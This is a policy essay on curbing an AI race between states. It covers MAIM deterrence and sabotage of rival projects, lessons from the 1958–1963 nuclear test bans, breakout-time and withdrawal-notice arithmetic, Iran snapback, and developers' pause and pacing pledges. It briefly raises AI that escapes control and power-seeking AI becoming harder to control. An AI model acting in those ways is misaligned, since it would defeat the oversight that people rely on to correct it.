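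Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to intervene. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

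The second reply is right about vague thresholds but doesn't solve the problem of observation. If a cyberattack blacked out Chicago, everyone would know that something terrible had happened, even without a threshold agreed beforehand, but a recursion in a data centre might look like normal operation.

Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspections to see. It could threaten other targets instead, but that would be blackmail on a much larger scale. He prefers a much earlier red line, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor that far more easily, but such a red line would also delay much useful and harmless AI.

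### Could it disable the project?

AI projects are vulnerable today because frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that developers can't easily put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax, and that a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

However, slowing a project is much easier than stopping it. Developers can restore a corrupted training run from a copy saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and MIRI notes in its essay that AI hardware is more varied and has many different operators. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, which he admits are a small sample, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects,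 and both kept advancing, only more slowly. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Whether the prospect of delay is enough to deter a state depends on how much it wants to win. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observed that a state that stops its own programme loses it, which is roughly what happens if a rival sabotages it. The threat therefore gives a state little extra reason not to try.

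Some invented numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose a government values success at 100, restraint at 0 and a ruined project at −5. If *s* is the chance that the project survives sabotage, the expected value of racing is 100*s* − 5(1 − *s*), which is positive when *s* is above about 5%. To deter this government, sabotage would have to defeat more than 95% of attempts. If the rival also threatened to do 45 of damage elsewhere, a ruined project would be worth −50, and sabotage would have to work only about two times in three.

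Strategists call the first kind of threat deterrence by denial and the second deterrence by punishment. Denial is usually steadier, but Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably need punishment to work, and attacks on targets unrelated to AI could easily escalate. The calculation would favor MAIM more if governments feared losing control of their own AI, since success would then be worth less than 100 to them.

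Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. If rivals tie their threats to the most dangerous methods, above all recursive self-improvement, the racing state has a reason to choose safer ones. It would also have to spend money and effort on defences instead of research. This is a fair reply, but it defends a weaker claim than the original, which was that no state would dare to race.

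### Could it avoid a war?

Cyberattacks between great powers are routine, but no nuclear-armed state has bombed another's data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials understand the stakes, and say that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject RAND's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that sabotage is self-defence against a rival's coercive bid for total dominance.

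Officials in Washington might sincerely regard the American AI project as protection against China, and take a Chinese attack on it as proof that they had needed that protection, much as in Jervis's spiral model.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the researchers think a state might take such a risk again, especially if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing recursive self-improvement. Taiwan would add to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed.

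Covert sabotage seems less likely to start a war, because the victim may not know whom to blame. Critics object that doubtful attribution weakens deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a developer who expects sabotage will be deterred whoever carries it out. This is true of the threat of sabotage, but it fits badly with their idea that a state can use early, mild attacks to signal that a rival has crossed a line. If China disables an American laboratory's cooling system as a warning, the laboratory has to work out that the failure was deliberate, that China and not Russia caused it, and that China was responding to a particular experiment. Russia would be a plausible suspect because, as Delaney notes, it can't compete in AI and so may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects.

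Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument for a case where China threatens an American project. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China expected this, he gives a 60% chance that it would act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did so, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%.

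The same figures imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, though he doesn't calculate this. That outcome need not be a war, because the Americans might carry on under attack. But on these guesses, two in five Chinese campaigns would fail to produce the retreat they were meant to force. These are one analyst's guesses, and other people's would differ a lot.

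### How nuclear deterrence differs

The name MAIM is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden act | A nuclear attack, which nobody could miss | Research progress, which outsiders may not see |
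| The response | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| How sure the response is | Nearly certain to do terrible damage | May fail, or cause only a delay |
| What survives a first strike | Submarines and mobile missiles | Perhaps nothing useful, if the winner's AI can block sabotage |

A surviving arsenal matters most because it lets a state wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a game-theory paper, expresses this as the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

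*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of acting. With invented values of 1 for *I* and 100 for *D*, a prize of about 12 is enough to tempt an attacker with a 90% chance of success. If most of the other side's missiles are safe in submarines and the chance is only 10%, the prize has to be 910.

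*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds no such protection in a race to artificial general intelligence. It assumes that the winner would dominate the loser in every domain, leaving the loser unable to retaliate, and that the loser would also suffer if the winner lost control of its AI. Under these assumptions, waiting is no longer safe. The result depends mostly on the assumption of total dominance, so it is less alarming if Mazarr is right about slow, uneven progress.

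Mazarr says that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so it is a poor guide to an attack on the United States or China. Hendrycks and Khoja also think it unfair to judge MAIM by the requirements of MAD, particularly because MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to something they can verify.

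Nuclear weapons also pose a problem for MAIM. China has less reason to fear for its survival if its nuclear weapons would still protect it against an American superintelligence, as Delaney thinks possible. If they would not, China has a strong reason to disable the American project, but it would have to do so while the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Hardening and the temptation to strike early

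A 2025 RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's projects with near paranoia. The temptation to attack depends partly on whether the target is becoming harder to hit.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders think an American project has a probability *p* of producing a decisive advantage, which would mean a loss of 100 for China. If China attacks, retaliation will mean a loss of 20, whether or not its suspicion was right. China can attack now or wait until it is certain.

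| The American project | Chance that an attack works now | Chance once China is certain | When attacking now beats waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed throughout | 80% | 80% | Never |
| Defences under construction | 80% | 20% | When *p* is above 25% |
| Already well defended | 20% | 20% | Never |

China can wait until it is sure before attacking an exposed project, because it loses nothing by waiting. Attacking a well-defended project isn't worthwhile at any level of suspicion. The danger is greatest for a moderately defended project, where a 30% suspicion would be enough for China to attack, and it would be wrong seven times in ten.

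This is why Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. They add that a state confirms its hostile intentions if, despite repeated warnings, it hardens its project and refuses to negotiate. Hardening alone would be weak evidence of hostility, because a laboratory has good reasons to keep out criminals and terrorists, and a government expecting sabotage would build defences even if it had no wish to dominate anyone.

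RAND work from 2026 recommends something close to the last row of the table. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the whole network of AI developers and suppliers more resilient. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that each back up the promise by dispersing, concealing and defending its AI sites and by keeping the means to retaliate.

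This might well be safer than MAIM once it was in place, but a country has to pass through the situation in the middle row to get there. It would also remove the restraint on racing, since a state that can't disrupt its rival's project has to rely on persuasion or keeping up. Mazarr accepts this, and his plan includes continued investment so that the United States doesn't fall decisively behind.

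### Where negotiation comes in

Talks could reduce the danger in the middle row. If China could see what an American project was doing, it could estimate *p* more accurately and would have less need to act on a suspicion. Both sides would know which activities to avoid if they agreed on a red line, and the Americans could use a crisis line to ask whether anyone had deliberately broken the cooling system.

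Hendrycks and Khoja go further and call deterrence an "organic pathway" to cooperation. They argue that wary states won't accept inspections or limits unless something enforces them, and that the power to disable a violator's project would do that. This is close to the Harmel argument that defence makes negotiation possible. The 2026 talks did not really test this claim, because neither government openly threatened the other's AI projects and they did not agree to any inspections.

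Measures that protect a project from sabotage often also hide it from inspectors. A country that spreads its chips among ordinary buildings makes them harder to attack and harder to count. A government that took MAIM seriously might also refuse to give inspectors a list of its sites, since the list could guide an attack.

According to Delaney, people who prefer MAIM to an American race would build data centres in remote places, away from military bases and essential services, so that an attack killed fewer people. They would also stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could watch and, if necessary, interfere. Delaney writes that people who prefer the race would harden data centres, learn to train models across many sites and threaten severe retaliation for any attack.

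Keeping security weak to preserve stability is very risky, because if Chinese intelligence can watch a model, somebody else can probably steal it. A country may be able to protect its sites without concealing them. It could declare a data centre, admit inspectors and still keep spare transformers, guards and air defences there. Inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, which they can learn even if the building is well defended.

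### Why it would probably be temporary

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, think deterrence might delay the most advanced systems for a while, giving researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to prepare. They consider deterrence especially worth examining if good evidence appears that a catastrophe is near or that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage.

They don't expect this deterrence to last. Sabotage works against large clusters in known places, but the better algorithms and chips that weaken a compute ceiling will gradually remove those targets too, and threatening a data centre does not stop those advances.

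The remaining options would also become more violent. AI may get good at finding and repairing flaws in its own developers' software, and better surveillance may keep out human saboteurs. A state that wanted to keep threatening its rival would then have only missiles left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that considers firing on a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training a forbidden model there. The government might make this mistake because the rival has begun to hide its work.

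MAIM also requires decision-makers on both sides to believe in it already. A leader who has never taken superintelligence seriously won't expect a rival to attack a project for getting close to it, and may order the project to go ahead.

It is also unclear whether the extra time would make AI safer. Governments in this kind of standoff would want systems that could outwit and overpower a rival, and training AI to seek power over some people may make it harder for anyone to control, though governments might also train it that way in a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear war, but they think eventual escalation is quite plausible if rivals never reduce their threats against each other.

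## Staying able to resume if an agreement fails

A government that has stopped some of its AI work under an agreement needs a response to cheating that is less dangerous than sabotage. The obvious one is to resume the work. Whether it can do so in time depends on what it kept going during the agreement. When the Soviet Union broke the moratorium on nuclear testing in 1961, the United States had kept rather little of its own testing program going.

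### The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 Dwight Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The three countries would meanwhile negotiate a permanent ban in Geneva. After a last Soviet explosion on 3 November, none of them tested for almost three years, although they had signed no treaty and admitted no inspectors. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though he promised to give notice first.

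On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. It set off 45 devices in 65 days, including the largest bomb ever exploded, at about 50 megatons by most current estimates. Nobody could have organised so many tests in two days, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing while diplomats were still negotiating.

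*An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) reports that the United States had dismantled most of its testing equipment in Nevada and the Pacific. On 30 June 1961, two months before the Soviet announcement, it also dissolved the military task force that had run the Pacific tests. Ogle was a physicist who had helped run the American tests, and colleagues finished the book after his death.

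Some officials had wanted to prepare but were afraid of being seen doing so. In May 1961 Austin Betts, who oversaw weapons work at the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that any disclosure might suggest the United States was not negotiating in good faith. Contractors therefore charged work on test tunnels to a research programme on detecting foreign explosions. Betts could think of no way to drill the vertical shafts that the Los Alamos laboratory wanted without attracting attention. Norman Ramsey, a physicist who advised the commission, thought visible digging would not harm the talks, but caution prevailed. At the end of August nobody had authorised the drilling, and officials were still planning to buy the cable the tests would need.

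The United States nevertheless exploded a device underground on 15 September. This was a limited achievement, because Betts had told the laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than getting good measurements. It was also partly luck that the laboratories still had experienced people. They had kept them by putting them to work on nuclear rockets, explosives for civil engineering and the detection programme, but Ogle's editors admit that nobody had planned this as a way to stay ready.

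No such projects had kept the teams for atmospheric testing together. American atmospheric tests resumed only in April 1962, almost six months after the Soviet series had ended. Officials had estimated in September 1961 that large overseas tests would need at least three months of preparation, so unreadiness explains only part of the delay. John F. Kennedy was also reluctant to test in the atmosphere and was still offering Moscow a ban. Some of the tests went badly. In July a missile burned on its launch pad and contaminated the site with plutonium. The test it was meant for succeeded only at the fourth attempt, in October.

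All this was painful and expensive, but it didn't leave the United States at the Soviet Union's mercy, because the Americans had several times as many nuclear warheads and a few months of testing could not reverse that. The episode is good evidence of how readiness decays, but much weaker evidence of how much harm being unprepared would do in AI, where a lead of a few months might grow.

### The four safeguards of 1963

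In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal because the three governments could not agree on inspections. The treaty would have failed in the US Senate if the Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed it, according to the National Security Archive (2003). The Chiefs supported it once the White House had met their conditions.

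Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, included four assurances that became known as the safeguards:

- the United States would carry on underground tests "vigorously and diligently";
- it would maintain strong weapons laboratories;
- it would stay ready to resume tests in the environments the treaty closed;
- it would improve its means of detecting violations.

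The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, with 66 needed. Time reported that Kennedy had told the country any party could leave on three months' notice. American agencies planned to be able to resume atmospheric tests within two or three months, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Nuclear Tests* (1964), so in principle they could have been ready by the time another party's notice ran out. The agencies arranged a rehearsal near Johnston Island in the Pacific for October 1964, with aircraft and unloaded weapons.

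At first the government paid for this readiness properly. The Air Force kept modified bombers, aircraft fitted with instruments and a special wing in New Mexico that rehearsed with laboratory staff. But each year this readiness seemed less likely to be needed, and in 1969, under budget pressure, the agencies accepted a slower restart. By the mid-1970s the Johnston site cost $12 million a year and needed six months to become operational, according to *A Return to U.S. Atmospheric Tests* (1976), an article in the New Zealand student newspaper *Salient* that draws on American budget hearings. These figures cover only that site.

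Ogle's editors write that the readiness programme had effectively ended by 1975, when the Air Force withdrew its support and Gerald Ford deleted the word "promptly" from the promise. The Joint Chiefs still reported adequate support for readiness over the following year. Evidently, a government can keep certifying a capability after the people who would have to use it have lost confidence in it.

Kennedy had warned that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. A correspondent reminded him of this on the day of the Senate vote, in a letter printed in *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty* (1963).

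The same thing has since happened to underground testing, which the United States stopped in 1992. A 1993 presidential directive requires the ability to resume within two to three years, and Congress later asked for 18 months. The people who know how to carry out a test are retiring. *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves 2020), a study by an Air Force officer on a fellowship at Los Alamos, finds considerable uncertainty about how quickly the country could test again, "or even if" it could.

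Whether the safeguards weakened the ban depends on what one thinks the ban was for. It ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, and with them most of the fallout that had frightened the public, and the safeguards didn't change that. But the treaty still allowed underground tests and, as the National Security Archive observes, made them routine. The first safeguard then committed the United States to carrying them out. Most of the 1,054 American nuclear tests that Steeves counts took place after the treaty.

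The safeguards also preserved institutions that had reasons to resist a wider ban. When Jimmy Carter sought one in the late 1970s, Ogle helped persuade the government that it should be short and allow small nuclear experiments. His editors recount this with approval, since they believed the country could not safely rely on weapons it had stopped testing. More than thirty years without American tests have made that view harder to defend. So the safeguards probably did more damage to the next agreement than to the one they accompanied, although without them there would likely have been no treaty in 1963.

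### What the safeguards would mean for AI

Suppose the United States and China have agreed on a ceiling for training compute. Each safeguard has a fairly close equivalent.

| Safeguard of 1963 | AI equivalent | What it preserves | Risk to the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground tests | Research and training below the ceiling | Knowledge of current methods | Better algorithms make the ceiling less effective |
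| Strong laboratories | Engineers kept on related work | People who can run very large training jobs | A lobby for ending the limit |
| Readiness for atmospheric tests | Idle chips, or chips that can switch to training | A short restart | A head start for a cheater |
| Better detection | Inspectors, sensors and intelligence | Early warning | Exposure of secrets |

Permitted research would probably do the most to keep a country ready, and also the most to wear the ceiling down.

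The lesson of 1961 for staffing is to give people useful work close to the forbidden kind. Engineers who keep 30,000 chips running for customers will retain many of the skills needed for a giant training run. If a government paid them to watch over an idle data centre, the good ones would leave. Some skills may fade anyway, because certain faults appear only at full scale. During the moratorium, American designers certified weapons they had never detonated, and later tests showed that several had serious defects.

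Keeping compute idle is expensive, since the 32,000 H100 chips in the earlier example of a training run at the ceiling would cost about $1 billion at mid-2025 prices and lose value every year they sat unused. Convertible compute is much cheaper because the owner could use the same chips to run models for users behind slow network links, then restore the fast links if the agreement collapsed. But an inspector can confirm that a chip is switched off far more easily than that a running chip is doing only permitted work.

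A government that monitors its rivals also has to have people whose job is to act on warnings. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) imagines an American government project to build AGI and recommends a unit that would track rivals' progress and plan detailed responses to events such as the theft of a model or a rival's success. A government under a training limit could use the same kind of unit, mainly because officials who have already debated their options will choose a response faster.

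### The timing condition

Being able to resume protects a state only if it can resume soon enough. Breakout time is how long a violator needs, from the start of cheating, to gain an advantage that others can no longer offset. The condition is:

time to detect + time to decide + time to restart < breakout time

If inspectors need one month to find a violation, leaders one month to agree on a response and engineers four months to restart, the ability to resume protects the other side only if breakout takes more than six months. A violator that needs five months will win a month before the other side restarts, while one that needs eight will face a competitor before it has won and may decide the attempt isn't worthwhile.

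In 1961 detection took no time, because the Soviet government announced what it was doing. An AI violator would presumably keep quiet. The time needed to decide is also easy to underestimate. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the delay in reaching the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But it may take weeks to establish that an odd power reading in Guizhou comes from a forbidden training run, and longer to persuade allies who are reluctant to believe it.

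Faster algorithmic progress shortens breakout time but doesn't speed up officials' decisions. Suppose breakout takes 12 months when the agreement begins, all spent training on a fixed number of hidden chips. The table shows the effect of reducing the compute needed for the same capability, assuming detection and decision together still take two months.

| Time since the agreement began | Breakout if compute needs halve every year | Restart must take less than | Breakout if they halve every six months | Restart must take less than |
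|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 months | 10 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| One year | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Two years | 3 months | 1 month | About 3 weeks | Impossible |

A state that needs four months to restart is safe for one year at the slower rate of progress and six months at the faster one. After two years at the faster rate, no reserve would be large enough, because the violator would finish before anyone agreed on a response.

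These figures probably overstate how much better algorithms would shorten a breakout, because part of that time goes to hiring people, building sites and running failed experiments, which algorithms don't speed up as much. But the figures are too optimistic about detection, because a smaller training run is also harder to find. If detection takes three months instead of one, the original six months becomes eight. A fixed limit eventually stops protecting the states that obey it, so governments would need to decide at the start how it should change or end.

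### How a limit on AI should end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) works through that decision for a ceiling on training compute. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that a few weaker AI powers may have stayed out, and that no signatory can switch off another's data centres. He calls anything that triggers a higher ceiling a "relaxation condition". If the ceiling rises far enough, the agreement is effectively over.

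He looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear weapons, missile defences, biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate. None specified achievements that would make the treaty unnecessary. They mostly covered what happens when a state wants to leave before the treaty has done its job. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice. The START treaty of 1991 on long-range nuclear weapons required six months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that had endangered the departing state's supreme interests.

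Finke judges the possible conditions by four standards. In order of importance, a condition should track the real danger accurately, leave states enough sovereignty, be easy to verify and have worked before. These standards conflict. Everyone can verify that five years have passed, for example, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Progress in "preparedness", which includes both technical safety and society's ability to cope, is the only condition he rates as highly accurate, but it has little precedent, and experts don't agree on how to measure it. A period without serious AI accidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. Even if systems held below a ceiling behave well, people may learn little from that about how stronger ones would behave.

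Finke therefore recommends postponing the hardest question, which is when the limit could be relaxed. The limit would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. He bases the plan on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and adopted binding limits two years later, but he would impose the limit on AI from the first day. The plan is sensible, but it gives a state that wants the limit to end a reason to block every proposal for five years.

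A state could also withdraw earlier, in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on how fast a country outside the treaty could catch up if it had just acquired enough chips to train at the ceiling and was starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build, though the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site was 12 months. A signatory that gave notice when building began would be out of the treaty by the time it finished. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, since nearly three quarters of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites had longer notice periods.

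His calculation leaves out the time a signatory needs to notice the building work and decide to withdraw. If each step takes a month, the signatory would be free of the ceiling after six months, not four. The outsider would need four months to build and perhaps three more to train its model, so the signatory would still be free a month before the model was finished. With these figures, any notice period over five months would be too long.

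But notice also protects the countries that stay in the agreement. If China gave four months' notice, the United States might need a month to decide what to do and four more to restart, so China could exceed the ceiling a month before the United States was ready. The United States would therefore need at least five months' notice. A notice period of exactly five months would satisfy both requirements but leave no room for error. If preparation cut the restart to one month, any period between two and five months would work. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

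Notice periods are also open to abuse. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of its notice period remained. Many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal as valid. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring a country that suspends its withdrawal to give full notice again before leaving.

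### Snapback and the Iran nuclear agreement

A state that responds to cheating by withdrawing gives up the agreement. A snapback clause lets it restore penalties quickly while the agreement still exists. The best-known example is in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and admit more inspectors in return for sanctions relief. A central aim of the deal was to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that this was two or three months without the limits, which were supposed to extend it to at least a year.

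The negotiators expected that Russia or China might veto new UN sanctions on Iran, so they designed a way to restore the old ones that no veto could block. Any participant could report serious non-compliance to the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back.

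The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, but most of the Council held that a country that had left the agreement could no longer use its clauses. Britain, France and Germany were still in the agreement, and they triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the power expired. They offered a delay if Iran resumed talks with the United States, gave inspectors access and accounted for its enriched uranium. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

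Snapback restored the UN's bans on arms sales to Iran, Iranian uranium enrichment, and Iranian work on missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It also restored the UN's freezes on the assets of listed people and companies. The European Union restored its own sanctions on Iranian oil and banks.

Restoring the sanctions could not make every country enforce them. Russia and China called the move legally void, and China was by far the largest buyer of Iranian oil. It also could not return Iran's nuclear program to its 2015 state. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and its engineers had learned to build much better centrifuges. Inspectors lost track of the uranium after the bombing. Iran agreed to a new inspection arrangement on 9 September but declared it void after the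 sanctions returned.

The clause worked as intended and took 30 days. But governments were again slow to decide, and didn't use it until six years after the first breaches, when most of what it was supposed to prevent had already happened.

For AI, Washington and Beijing could build snapback into the measures each controls, without a UN vote. The United States might suspend its limits on rented chips for three months at a time, with the limits returning unless officials renewed the suspension. China already does roughly this with its ban on mineral exports. Such a clause would not remove a model that the cheater had already trained, just as sanctions could not remove what Iranian engineers had learned. Snapback can therefore add to the penalty for cheating, but the other side would still need the ability to catch up.

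### When a reserve is also a head start

An obvious objection to a reserve is that idle chips would let a cheater start as quickly as an honest state. The timing condition shows when this matters. Suppose that building a large data centre takes seven months, starting it up takes one and training a decisive model takes four. A violator then needs 12 months without a reserve and five with one. An honest state needs eight months to restart without a reserve and one month with it. Suppose also that detection and decision normally take a month each, but that inspectors watching the reserve would notice almost at once if somebody switched it on.

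| Arrangement | Breakout (months) | Detect, decide and restart (months) | Margin (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserves | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Only the violator has a reserve | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Equal reserves, no inspectors | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Equal inspected reserves, violator uses its own | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Equal inspected reserves, violator builds a hidden site | 12 | 3 | 9 |

The objection is right about a reserve that only one side holds, or that one side hides. Without inspectors, equal reserves give neither side an advantage, because they save the violator and the honest state the same seven months. Each government would have spent perhaps a billion dollars to end up in the same relative position, and both would be more nervous because a violation and the response to it would happen faster. With inspectors, a violator that touches its reserve sets off an alarm, while one that avoids the alarm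 has to build from nothing against an opponent that can restart in a month.

Each remedy has its own weakness. A declared reserve, like any other list of chips, can help an attacker choose targets and may be incomplete.

An equal ability to resume is hard to define, because thirty thousand American chips are more powerful than the same number of Chinese ones, and the side with better algorithms can do more with the same chips. The two sides could try to equalise the time each needs to restart, perhaps through announced drills like the one near Johnston Island in 1964. The drills would have to be announced because an unannounced one would look the same as a breakout from the agreement.

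Inspectors can warn of a violation but can't stop it. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals from its nuclear facilities and expelled the inspectors. Other governments knew within days, but the warning made little difference because none of them had a good response ready. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could keep the fast network cables that connect the chips in a sealed store, so a government that wanted to restart would have to break in and then spend some weeks reconnecting the chips. A government that had kept to the agreement would face the same delay if the agreement failed and it needed to resume.

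Finke mentions a stronger proposal, in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can stop the others' work by withholding its key. This would work well against a cheater if the hardware could resist tampering by a state. But if restarting also required the other side's key, an honest state could not resume work without its rival's permission. The system would therefore have to release the keys automatically if a party expelled inspectors or withdrew from the agreement.

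It is also unclear who would own the reserve. The US government controlled its bombers and its Pacific test site, and could order them kept ready for as long as Congress paid. But private companies hold most of the country's advanced AI chips and employ nearly all the engineers who know how to use them.

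## What AI developers can do across borders

The companies that own those chips face much the same problem as their governments. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to one that carries on, so it has good reason to promise restraint only if its competitors do too. In November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay.

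Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest American competitor and nine months ahead of the best Chinese one. A three-month pause would change those leads as follows.

| Who pauses for three months | Lead over the American competitor | Lead over the Chinese competitor |
|---|---|---|
| The company alone | None | 6 months |
| All American frontier developers | 3 months | 6 months |
| American and Chinese developers | 3 months | 9 months |

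The company would much prefer the second row to the first, because a pause by every American developer gives it time for safety work without falling behind its domestic competitors. This makes its offer to slow down if others do believable, but its competitors can see how it would benefit.

### From a pledge to pause to a plan for pacing

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes an early version of such an offer. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause the relevant work and tell the other developers, who would pause similar work until they had precautions in place. Companies could do this voluntarily under public pressure, by agreement, through a shared auditor, or because the law required it.

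Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy originally came close to an unconditional promise to pause if a model became too dangerous for the company's safeguards to handle. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 and no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies should treat such commitments like early versions of a product, releasing them in rough form and revising them often. That is a reasonable way to learn about risk, but it gives rivals less reason to match the commitments. A Chinese developer deciding whether to match Anthropic's pledge would have had to consider that Anthropic could rewrite it unilaterally.

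In July more than 1,100 employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. Dario Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits on progress among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but neither endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

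Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't slow a developer that uses the unreleased model to build the next one. It may also alarm a foreign government, which then has to guess how capable the model is.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In November Amodei asked Congress for binding rules instead, including a 60- to 90-day waiting period before a much more capable model may help improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period on its own.

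| Commitment | Depends on others? | Who could check it | What happens if a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause (until February 2026) | No | Mainly Anthropic | It could rewrite the policy, and did |
| Endorsement of the July letter | No | Nobody, since an endorsement sets no measurable limit | Embarrassment, and perhaps resignations |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | The evaluators | They can publish, but the company could end their access |
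| Limits agreed among developers | Yes | Evaluators at each company | Nothing agreed yet |
| White House accord | No | Each company's outside auditor | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Anthropic, and evaluators with enough access | Anthropic can change it |
| The law Amodei proposes | It would bind all American frontier developers | Government or licensed testers | Officials could block training or release |

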